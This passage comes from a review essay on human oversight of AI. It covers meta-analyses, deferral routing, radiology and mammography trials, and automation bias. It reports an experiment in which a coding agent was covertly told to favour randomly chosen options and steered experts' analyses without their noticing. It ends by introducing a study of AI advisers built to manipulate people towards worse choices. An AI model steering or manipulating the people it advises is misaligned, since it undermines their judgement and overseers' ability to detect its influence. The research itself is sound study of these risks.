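The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = +0.53). In experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out eight outlying experiments shrinks this difference to −0.20. The loss evidently persists, but I would not conclude that it has grown since the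 earlier analysis, because the intervals overlap and the studies differ.

AI agents did nearly all the work of this update, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. The team checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and a second agent built on a different company's model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions. These checks were small, and an agent may have misread some experimental designs. A bigger limitation is that only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come with a measurement of the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether the person improved on the AI.

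There is less evidence about doctors who use language models. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten eligible studies in searches up to June 2025. Only two could contribute to the estimate for diagnostic accuracy, which had a confidence interval ranging from a near-total loss to a 32-fold gain. In studies that also tested the model alone, doctors using the model did not always outperform it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who used it missed most of the help it could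 have given.

As AI gets more accurate, it becomes harder for human review to improve its decisions. If an AI is right about 990 cases in 1,000, a reviewer who corrects all ten errors but wrongly overrides ten correct decisions leaves accuracy unchanged. More tasks will also fall into the group where the AI is better alone, which is where human-AI pairs have lost the most. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) cites a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which a better AI made the team perform worse.

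An organisation could easily miss that its people and AI together do worse than the AI alone. In the 2026 analysis, AI help improved people's performance most when the AI alone was better than they were. A hospital that compared its radiologists' performance before and after buying such a tool would see a large improvement and might credit the partnership, without learning that the tool would have done better by itself. Vaccaro similarly told MIT Sloan that many organisations may overestimate how well their current systems work.

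People may still have a useful role. A radiologist may have knowledge that the software lacks, and a highly accurate AI may still be poor at one recognisable kind of case. But as AI improves, it becomes harder to justify having a person check everything, and more important to work out where human judgement is better than the AI's.

### Sending each case to the better judge

Instead of having a person review every case, people and AI can divide the cases between them. In "learning to defer", engineers train a system, which I will call the router, to decide whether the AI or a person should answer each case. Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the router minimises errors if it sends a case to the person when she is more likely than the AI to be right, given everything the router can observe about the case. They give the example of online moderation, where a model removes obviously prohibited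 posts and human moderators handle the ambiguous ones.

Suppose the hospital has 800 easy scans and 200 hard ones. The AI is right on 95% of the easy scans and 70% of the hard ones, while the radiologist is right on 85% of the easy scans and 90% of the hard ones. She might do better on the hard scans because they depend on the patient's history, and worse on the easy ones because there are so many of them.

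| Who reads the scans | Right on 800 easy scans | Right on 200 hard scans | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 760 | 140 | 90% |
| Radiologist alone | 680 | 180 | 86% |
| AI reads easy scans, radiologist reads hard ones | 760 | 180 | 94% |

The radiologist is less accurate than the AI overall, but sending her a fifth of the scans and leaving the rest to the AI is more accurate than using either alone, without either having to improve. To reach the same 94% accuracy by reviewing all 1,000 scans, she would have to correct 40% of the AI's errors without wrongly changing any of its correct answers, or 58% if she wrongly changed one correct answer in fifty.

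However, routing weakens oversight. The system makes fewer mistakes overall, but 40 of the 60 that remain are on easy scans that no person has looked at, so nobody can notice them before they reach a patient.

### When the router misjudges difficulty

The 94% figure assumes that the router always identifies which scans are hard. In this example, sending a hard scan to the radiologist raises the chance of a right answer by 20 percentage points, and sending her an easy one lowers it by 10. Routing therefore beats the AI alone only if more than a third of the scans she receives are hard. If the router picked 200 scans at random, about 160 would be easy, and overall accuracy would be 89.2%, which is lower than the AI's accuracy alone.

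A router can fail in this way even if its estimates are correct on average. A router might rate the AI's chance of being right at 90% on every scan and the radiologist's at 86%. Both figures are accurate across the 1,000 scans, but the router will never send her anything. Nalisnick and colleagues prove more generally that the router's estimates must be fine-grained enough to locate the cases where each party is better. This gets harder as the person's expertise grows, and becomes impossible when she relies on information that the system cannot observe. If only the radiologist knows that one of two patients takes blood thinners, their scans may look identical to the software, and the router will treat them alike even though she may be the better judge of one.

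Training can push a router towards the same failure. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes how routing algorithms can come to favour whichever expert is usually the best choice, and proposes training methods that counteract this.

The person's accuracy also fluctuates with fatigue and cognitive biases, but most earlier routing methods assume it is fixed, according to *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou and Wynn, 2026). If a long shift cut the radiologist's accuracy on hard scans from 90% to 65%, routing would be 89% accurate, again less than the AI alone. Mou and Wynn's router uses the person's recent right and wrong answers to predict how reliable she will be on the next case. It outperformed earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. The router would be harder to use in a hospital, which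 may not learn for days whether a reading was right.

The AI's accuracy can also change, and more abruptly. *MPD²-Router* (2026) reports that in glaucoma screening tests, an AI's accuracy fell to 49.1% on images unlike those it was trained on. Of the routing methods compared, one sent 43.7% of cases to human experts and another sent 74.7%. In a busy clinic, that difference in staff workload could determine whether a method is workable.

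A hospital might prefer to start from the error rate it can tolerate. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) takes this approach, automating as much work as possible while keeping the error rate among answers released without review below a chosen limit. In the example above, the AI is wrong on 5% of the easy scans, so a hospital with a 2% limit could not release even those without review. Experts also have to check a sample of answers to estimate the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 1%, they would need to check about 300 randomly chosen answers and find no errors, or more if they found any.

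### Radiologists with an AI's predictions

The most detailed experiment on these questions comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist saw the AI's predictions for some X-rays but not others, and the same was true of the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the image to estimate the probability of each of several conditions. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged answers against the assessments of five experienced chest radiologists.

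The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they could see its probability estimates, their own moved about 18% closer to them, but on average their accuracy did not improve and they took slightly longer. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%, which shows that they had useful information the AI lacked. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that an ideal combination of the radiologists' judgement and the AI's would have outperformed either alone.

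The flat average concealed gains and losses that cancelled out. Radiologists did better when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain, somewhere in the middle of the range. Extra information should not make a rational reader worse, so Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists combined the two sources:

log-odds with the AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without the AI)

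The odds are the probability that the condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Someone who combined the information perfectly would have b and d both equal to 1, and would count the AI's prediction as evidence only to the extent that it added to her own reading. In the best-fitting model, b (the weight on the AI's evidence) was 0.26 and d (the weight on the radiologists' own evidence) was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own, which is the opposite of automation bias.

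The model attributes the harm to double counting rather than to underweighting alone, since someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the truth. The radiologist and the AI were looking at the same image, but she treated its prediction as independent evidence. Suppose that 10% of similar patients have a condition, and the radiologist, having noticed a faint shadow and discounted it, also puts the chance at 10%. The AI then says 30%. If its prediction is based on the same shadow, she has learned almost nothing and should stay near 10%. But if she compares its 30% with the usual 10%, it looks like new evidence, and with the estimated weights her answer rises to about 17%.

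Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should read each X-ray, given how the radiologists actually behaved. Their best policy assigned most cases to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Even when they gave missed diagnoses a very high weight, radiologists took part in only about half the cases. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the policy could reduce the harm from wrong decisions and save $4.90 of radiologist time per case.

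This is good evidence that showing an expert a more accurate prediction may not make her more accurate, and that a hospital should test how a tool affects its radiologists before assuming that it helps. It is weaker evidence for keeping people and AI apart in general. The radiologists had only brief training with the tool and got no feedback, and the AI was an academic model from 2019 that gave only probabilities. About 48% of the radiologists improved with it. Agarwal and colleagues think better training might change the result, and they leave open whether the result applies to generative AI. In an interview with MIT IDE, Moehring also suggested training AI to focus on information that people are not already using, so that less is double-counted.

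In a later experiment on fact-checking, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and sent the uncertain ones to people. People did best when they could see the AI's prediction, but showing it added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. The experiments differ on whether to hide an uncertain prediction, but in each, most of the benefit came from deciding which cases to automate and which to send to people. How an interface presents the AI's confidence may also matter, as a later section discusses.

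### Changing how many people look

Breast cancer screening in Sweden has tested dividing the work between radiologists and AI in a real health service. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram there. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard double reading or to screening with AI support. In the second group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score. As *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains, one radiologist read the mammograms with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

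The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers not found at screening but diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with double reading. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial does not establish that AI support reduced interval cancers. It was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did, since the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase.

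Results were more clearly favourable in breast cancer screening. Screening with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for double reading, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading to do with AI support.

The trial supports replacing the second reader with AI for most mammograms, at least in a programme like Sweden's. Unlike the chest X-ray experiment, it followed real patients for two years and measured cancers that appeared later, so its evidence about safety is much stronger. It also shows that radiologists can read images with AI marks on them without losing accuracy overall. But Gommers and colleagues tested the sorting and the marks together, so how much each contributed is unknown.

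The trial does not show complementarity either, because it had no group in which the AI read mammograms alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the radiologists' contribution could have been large, negligible or negative. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* comes closer to testing the AI alone, using about 116,000 cases from five screening services. The AI detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, and the first human reader detected 7.54. The AI would also have recalled 6.5% of women for further tests, compared with the reader's 5.5%. Radiologists would be worth keeping if they could dismiss those extra recalls without also dismissing the extra cancers, but neither study measured whether they can.

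## Why do people miss the AI's mistakes?

Human review makes an AI system more accurate only if the reviewer corrects enough of its errors, and in many experiments reviewers don't. Suppose the hospital's tool misses a faint bleed and the radiologist also reports a clear scan. She may have barely looked at it because forty others were waiting, or looked carefully but been unable to tell a thin layer of blood from the bone beside it. She may also have noticed something odd but decided not to hold up the report because the tool is nearly always right. The report is equally wrong in each case, but the remedy depends on the cause. A shorter queue would do little for a radiologist who can't recognise the bleed, nor would more training help much if she barely looked at the scan.

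### Noticing an error and objecting to it

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. The paper distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, which is how readily she reports one given the evidence she perceives. Response bias works like a threshold, and she objects once her suspicion rises above it.

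In the simplest version of the theory, every output arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong outputs arouse more on average, but the two groups overlap, because some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. If suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width in both groups, sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations:

d′ = z(share of wrong outputs she flags) − z(share of right outputs she flags)

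Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A reviewer who flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones has a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. A reviewer who flags 80% of both catches just as many errors, but her d′ is zero because she does no better than someone flagging 80% of outputs at random.

A hospital that counted only caught errors could not tell these two reviewers apart. It might also urge its staff to be more suspicious, which would lower their threshold for objecting, and they would then catch more errors but also reject more right answers. To catch more errors without rejecting more right answers, they need higher sensitivity, which comes from better information, more knowledge or more time with each case. The threshold depends on how common the reviewer thinks errors are and how she expects each kind of mistake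 to affect her. She will probably object less readily if her manager complains about delays, and more readily in the month after a colleague missed a bleed.

Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, which requires choosing a standard of fairness before measuring how well reviewers detect violations of it. Two reviewers with different standards will disagree about which of a hiring tool's rejections are errors.

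### Why reviewers stop flagging

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones will flag eight of the 10 errors and 99 of the 990 right answers. Only eight of her 107 flags, or about 7.5%, are real errors. If the system were wrong 10% of the time, 80 of her 170 flags would be real errors, or about 47%. Her ability is the same in both cases, but a smaller share of her flags are real errors with the more accurate system because it makes fewer errors for her to find.

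There is a 46% chance that her first ten flags will all be false alarms. Each one requires a second look and perhaps an awkward call to a colleague. The errors she doesn't flag have no immediate consequences for her, and she may never hear of them, since a patient whose bleed she missed may come back days later and see another doctor. So she gets frequent, immediate evidence that she objects too often and almost none that she objects too little. People who must approve every action an AI agent takes are in a similar position, as a later section describes.

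The natural response is to raise her threshold. This is what happens if she does so while her sensitivity stays the same:

| Share of right outputs she flags | False alarms per 1,000 outputs | Errors caught, out of 10 | Share of flags that are real errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99 | 8.0 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 50 | 6.8 | 12% |
| 1% | 10 | 4.2 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.7 | 63% |

By the last row, her objections are usually right and her colleagues probably take them seriously, but she lets through more than 80% of the errors.

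Raising the threshold isn't always a mistake. To keep the total harm as low as possible, she should object when

(chance of this evidence if the output is wrong) / (chance of it if the output is right) > (share right / share wrong) × (harm of a false alarm / harm of a missed error)

If 1% of outputs are wrong and a missed error does as much harm as a false alarm, she should object only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. If 10% are wrong, nine times is enough. In head scans, a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, which lowers the threshold. Even her original 99 false alarms were better than never objecting if a missed error does more than about 12 times the harm of a false alarm, as a missed bleed surely does. But false alarms take up her time while missed bleeds harm the patients, so the threshold that suits her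 may be much too high for them.

### Too busy to look, or too bored

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) wrote the classic synthesis of research on attention and automation, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They found that people become complacent, monitoring an automated system less closely than they should, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey argued that they overlap and that attention plays a central part in both.

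People can miss an AI's mistakes because other work competes for their attention. A radiologist in an emergency department may have to answer the phone or give a surgeon an opinion on another patient while using the tool. If the tool is right 99 times in 100, turning from it to a patient who needs a decision is usually sensible, even though the word "complacency" makes it sound like a fault of character. But the radiologist may then miss the error in the one case where the tool is wrong.

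People can miss an AI's mistakes even without a heavy workload. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed 35 experiments with nearly 20,000 participants and compared them with earlier reviews. One earlier review, by Lyell and Coiera, concluded that automation bias also affects people with a single task, and that it gets worse when the machine's output is harder to verify. In a more recent experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard, and those who examined its recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions. Warning people that the system could be wrong led them to check more. Stressing their responsibility for the decision had no significant effect, so organisations may not get more careful review by making someone sign for it.

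People also miss mistakes when they have too little to do. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand, and found that they missed more jumps as time went on. A radiologist who spends the afternoon checking a highly accurate tool is in a similar position. She may miss more errors partly because she becomes less able to tell them from correct results, and partly because, after hours without an error, she expects none and needs stronger evidence before she objects. Taking away her other duties would reduce the competition for her attention, but it would also make the checking more monotonous.

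### Seeing the AI's answer first

Many AI tools show their answer before users have formed their own. An answer seen early tends to pull later judgements towards it, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, included in Romeo and Conti's review, volunteers assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's suggestion before making up their minds were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

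An anchor also affects what people look for. In an experiment on chest X-rays published by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in 2021, doctors tended to look for evidence that supported the advice they received, whether they were told it came from a person or an AI. A radiologist who has just read "no bleed" may likewise look for signs that the scan is clear and stop once she has found some.

Having more time can make people less anchored to an AI's suggestion. Cao and colleagues found that people stayed closer to the suggestion when they had less time for their final decision, and trusted themselves more when they had longer to study the problem beforehand. In spatial reasoning, however, participants resisted the AI's suggestions even when they had to hurry.

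People can still miss the AI's mistakes when they give their own answer before seeing the AI's. Cabitza and colleagues tested both orders with 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists. Seeing the AI's answer first made the doctors more accurate, but it also made them more easily swayed by wrong advice. Doctors who answered first sometimes clung to their own diagnosis when the AI disagreed, and became too trusting of the AI when it agreed.

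### Errors the reviewer cannot recognise

Even an attentive radiologist with plenty of time will miss an error she doesn't know enough to recognise. In another study from the review, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms along with a category of cancer risk suggested by an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly 19.8% of the time and the most experienced 45.5%.

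Experience made the radiologists less likely to accept a category that was too high, but it made little difference to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the AI did not flag a problem. Matzen and colleagues similarly found, in visual search experiments, that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than one it had marked wrongly. A false alarm gives the reviewer a place to check, but to find a missed bleed she must search the whole scan as if she didn't have the tool, which is the work it was meant to save.

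Learning about AI does not replace this kind of knowledge. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside ordinary medical resources. For a randomly chosen half, the recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

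The physicians given flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases for the physicians given flawed advice and 90.5% for the others. These averages cover all six cases, so if the harm was confined to the three with planted errors, the adjusted drop in those three was about 28 points.

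The trial's title attributes this to automation bias, but the comparison can't isolate that effect. The other group had sound advice on all six cases, so a physician who spotted every planted error and worked out those cases alone would still have been at a disadvantage. A group with no AI would have shown how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from lacking good advice. Without an untrained group, the trial also can't show whether the course helped. Still, these physicians had studied how to question a language model and were free to ignore it, yet they did much worse when it was wrong. Reviewers may also lose medical knowledge if software does most of their work, as a later section discusses.

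### Does advice carry more weight when it comes from a machine?

People can rely too much on an AI's advice without deferring to machines in particular, since they also anchor on a colleague's opinion. To test whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine, researchers have to keep the advice the same and change only its apparent source. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) did this with 1,339 teachers in Greece.

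Each teacher saw a student's work with a deliberately wrong score of 5 out of 10. In the harsh version, four of the student's five answers were correct and the fair mark was 8. In the lenient version, only one was correct and the fair mark was 2. The researchers randomly attributed the score to a colleague or an AI grading system, then asked the teacher what mark the work deserved. A list alongside the work showed which answers were correct, so teachers did not need unusual skill to see that the score was wrong.

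When the score was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague ended up 1.38 points from the fair mark on average, and those who thought it came from an AI ended up 1.58 points away, about 14% farther. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label added 0.30 points to the distance from the fair mark (95% interval 0.10 to 0.50), or about 22%.

For lenient scores, the gap was 1.93 points with the colleague's label and 1.81 with the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The interval around the adjusted estimate runs from −0.63 to +0.41, which does not rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh scores. However, a combined analysis found that the label's effect differed between the two versions.

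The label's effect was smaller than the error that remained under either label. The harsh score was three points too low, and teachers left nearly half of that error in place even when they thought a colleague had given the score. They may have anchored on the 5 or had their own views about what four correct answers deserve. No group marked the same work without seeing a score, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

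The AI label's effect on harsh scores was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because some of the intervals overlap. But schools have no reason, based on these results, to assume that teachers who are keen on technology will be the best reviewers.

In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou suggests that people see strictness in an AI as a sign of competence, but don't assume a lenient one is competent. The experiment supports this explanation only weakly. Its statistical analysis links about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores to the grader's perceived ability, but teachers rated the supposed human grader as more able than the AI in both versions of the experiment. They also gave these ratings after choosing a mark, so some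 may have been justifying their choice.

People sometimes follow AI advice even when they say they think little of it. In the 2021 chest X-ray experiment, radiologists rated advice lower in quality when they believed it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in how much they relied on the AI. Romeo and Conti conclude from results like these that excess trust alone does not explain automation bias, although they still count trust and task complexity among the main factors. Their review excluded conference papers, where computer scientists publish much of their work on this subject, and did not pool the results statistically. It makes a good case that automation bias has many causes, but provides little evidence of how much each contributes.

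### When following the advice hides the error

Reviewers might learn when to distrust an AI by seeing how its cases turn out. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments, with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

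In fact, the labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it was useless. At the end, the doctors rated how effective the drug was for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

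| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Effective drug: share treated** | 89% | 56% |
| **Effective drug: average rating (correct: 50)** | 69.5 | 51 |
| **Useless drug: share treated** | 78% | 37% |
| **Useless drug: average rating (correct: 0)** | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors' own choices helped hide the error. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. At the true recovery rates, about 19 people in the first group and 14 in the second would get better. The "highly sensitive" group did fare better, but only because the doctors had treated more of its patients. In the second experiment, they left just six or seven "highly sensitive" patients untreated, which gave them little chance to notice that people recovered without the drug.

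The same could happen to a radiologist. If she never rechecks scans that the tool has cleared, she will rarely find a bleed it missed, and she may take this as evidence that she doesn't need to check.

In the first experiment, neither the doctors' general attitudes to AI nor their opinion of this AI's reliability significantly predicted how much its labels swayed their treatment decisions. This is further evidence that trust, at least as people report it in a questionnaire, is not the whole explanation. The study did not test whether the labels were more persuasive because they came from an AI, since no group saw labels from another source. In the team's earlier experiments, members of the public made the same mistakes when the researchers had not explicitly said that the labels came from an AI.

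The doctors knew nothing else about the disease, so it was reasonable to start by treating patients according to the label. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to an established classification is often good practice in medicine. The final ratings are harder to defend, because by then each doctor had seen 60 outcomes.

### Rejecting good advice, and accepting what fits

Reviewers can also give an AI's predictions too little weight, as the radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues did. First impressions can lead people to rely on AI too much or too little. Nourani and colleagues found that people who saw a system's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while those who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. In an experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, 9,000 people identified aircraft with an AI's help. Those who knew least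 about AI tended to reject its advice, those with moderate knowledge accepted too much of it, and those who knew most struck the best balance.

Making reviewers more suspicious may therefore replace one failure with another. The same person can also rely on a system too much when its advice suits her and too little when it doesn't, which researchers call selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested this in the Netherlands by asking people whether to end teachers' contracts. When an algorithm gave a teacher a low score, participants were more inclined to end the contract if the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name than if the name was Dutch, even though the scores were similar. The pattern did not appear in another experiment with civil servants, run shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory algorithm. Participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert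 in any of the experiments.

Selten and colleagues' study of 124 police officers and Bashkirova and Krpan's study of mental health diagnoses also found no automation bias. Participants in both tended to accept recommendations that matched their own judgement and to doubt the rest. Romeo and Conti reply that this does not explain why some people follow wrong advice despite stating doubts about it. They also point out that mental health practitioners are unusually wary of AI. The findings may be compatible, because people with a firm opinion can use it to judge the AI's answer, while people without one have little to judge it by.

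Selective adherence can do harm even when review reduces the number of errors. Suppose a tool wrongly recommends dismissing 20 teachers with Dutch names and 20 with Moroccan names, and reviewers reverse 15 of the Dutch-named teachers' dismissals but only five of the Moroccan-named teachers'. The review halves the number of wrongful dismissals, but three-quarters of the teachers who still wrongly lose their jobs have Moroccan names, even though the tool made as many errors about one group as the other.

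## How does the AI's own behaviour steer the people who check it?

Software that reads head scans gives a probability or marks a region. An assistant built on a language model can also argue for its reading, answer objections and draft the report that the radiologist signs. How it does these things can change the radiologist's decision even when everything it writes is true.

The effect is hardest to see in decisions that have no agreed right answer. Suppose the radiologist finds a faint line that may be a little blood or a flaw in the image. She could recommend a second scan in six hours or send the patient home with a list of warning signs. Competent radiologists would disagree, and the patient's later progress may not settle the matter, because a sensible choice can still end badly. If the assistant drafts a recommendation for a second scan and she signs it, researchers cannot check her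 reliance on it against a correct answer. They can still measure how much the assistant influences such decisions by randomly choosing which option it favours and seeing whether people's decisions follow.

### A coin flip behind the agent's advice

People usually assume that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of interventions, to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's advisory service. Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then advised the board whether to expand or end the service.

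The analysis involved four choices, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare how farms changed over time or their levels after statistical adjustment. They also had to decide whether to estimate the effect for enrolled farms or for all members, and whether large farms should count for more. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, leave the data alone, and change its mind if the evidence clearly went the other way.

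The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. So a given option was about 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen when the agent argued for it (about 86%) than when the agent argued against it (about 14%).

| Outcome that Herdağdelen and colleagues registered | Effect of the agent's preference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of option in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
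| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
| Abandoning a side already taken | +53 points | < 0.001 |

The direct effect on the final recommendation was much weaker and could be due to chance, but the agent could still influence the recommendation through the earlier analytical choices. The board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%, and each choice could move the estimate by several points, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Suppose one set of choices gives a gain of 6% and another gives 1%. An analyst who lets the agent make those choices can weigh the result entirely by herself and still reach the recommendation favored by the agent's randomly assigned preferences. In an exploratory analysis, the preferences assigned for the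 four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the service, whereas always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

Most analysts remembered their decisions accurately, but when the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. None of the analysts suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences. Those who always followed the agent were as confident as the rest.

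### Persuaded, or just going along?

Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the agent convinced the analysts or they just didn't object, and there is evidence for both. On 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, and on 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. An analyst who has no view and hears a competent argument for a defensible option has no obvious reason to refuse it. She might accept the same argument from a colleague, and because no group in the trial had a human adviser, we can't tell whether the influence was specific to AI.

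But analysts who had already taken a position switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with it. The 53-point effect implies that they switched only about 7% of the time when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the influence.

The trial has several weaknesses. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. This matters little for an effect of 72 points, but the borderline effects should be read with caution. The trial used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third of them had at most two years' experience in analysis. The agent also had an instruction to take sides, which an ordinary agent would not have.

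An agent may have preferences even if nobody assigns it any. When the researchers ran the agent without assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If 100 teams used it to study similar questions and followed it as often as these analysts did, about 86 would measure productivity in the same way. Their reports would appear to show broad agreement among independent experts, but most of that agreement would come from the model they all used.

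An organisation would still have good reasons to keep the agent. Only 6% of the analyses done with it (about three of 50) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it (six of 11), and the median time was 65 minutes rather than 90. But the researchers did not randomise this comparison. The 11 analysts who worked without AI had chosen not to use it, and they may differ from the others in skill, habits or patience.

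*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Khape et al., 2026) found a less favourable pattern among people who all used an agent. Twenty professionals with varying experience in data science completed a hiring assessment while thinking aloud. The heaviest delegators got further through the assessment, but their solutions were more often invalid. Experts were readier to sacrifice some progress so that they could split the work into parts and check what the agent had produced. A study of 20 people can only suggest this pattern, but the two studies are compatible, because an agent may prevent coding errors while making it easier for users to submit an analysis they don't understand.

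A reviewer who looks only for errors will miss the kind of influence that Herdağdelen and colleagues found, because it involves no errors. In the hospital, a senior radiologist auditing reports might approve every recommendation for a second scan as reasonable and never learn that the department now makes twice as many because of how an AI assistant drafts its reports.

### Advisers with a hidden aim

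The agent in the cooperative trial argued honestly for defensible options, but other researchers have tested advisers that try to lead people to worse ones. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025; published in PNAS in September 2026) describes an experiment with 233 participants. Each participant considered three everyday problems, either purchases such as a fitness tracker or personal troubles such as a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one of which the researchers designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

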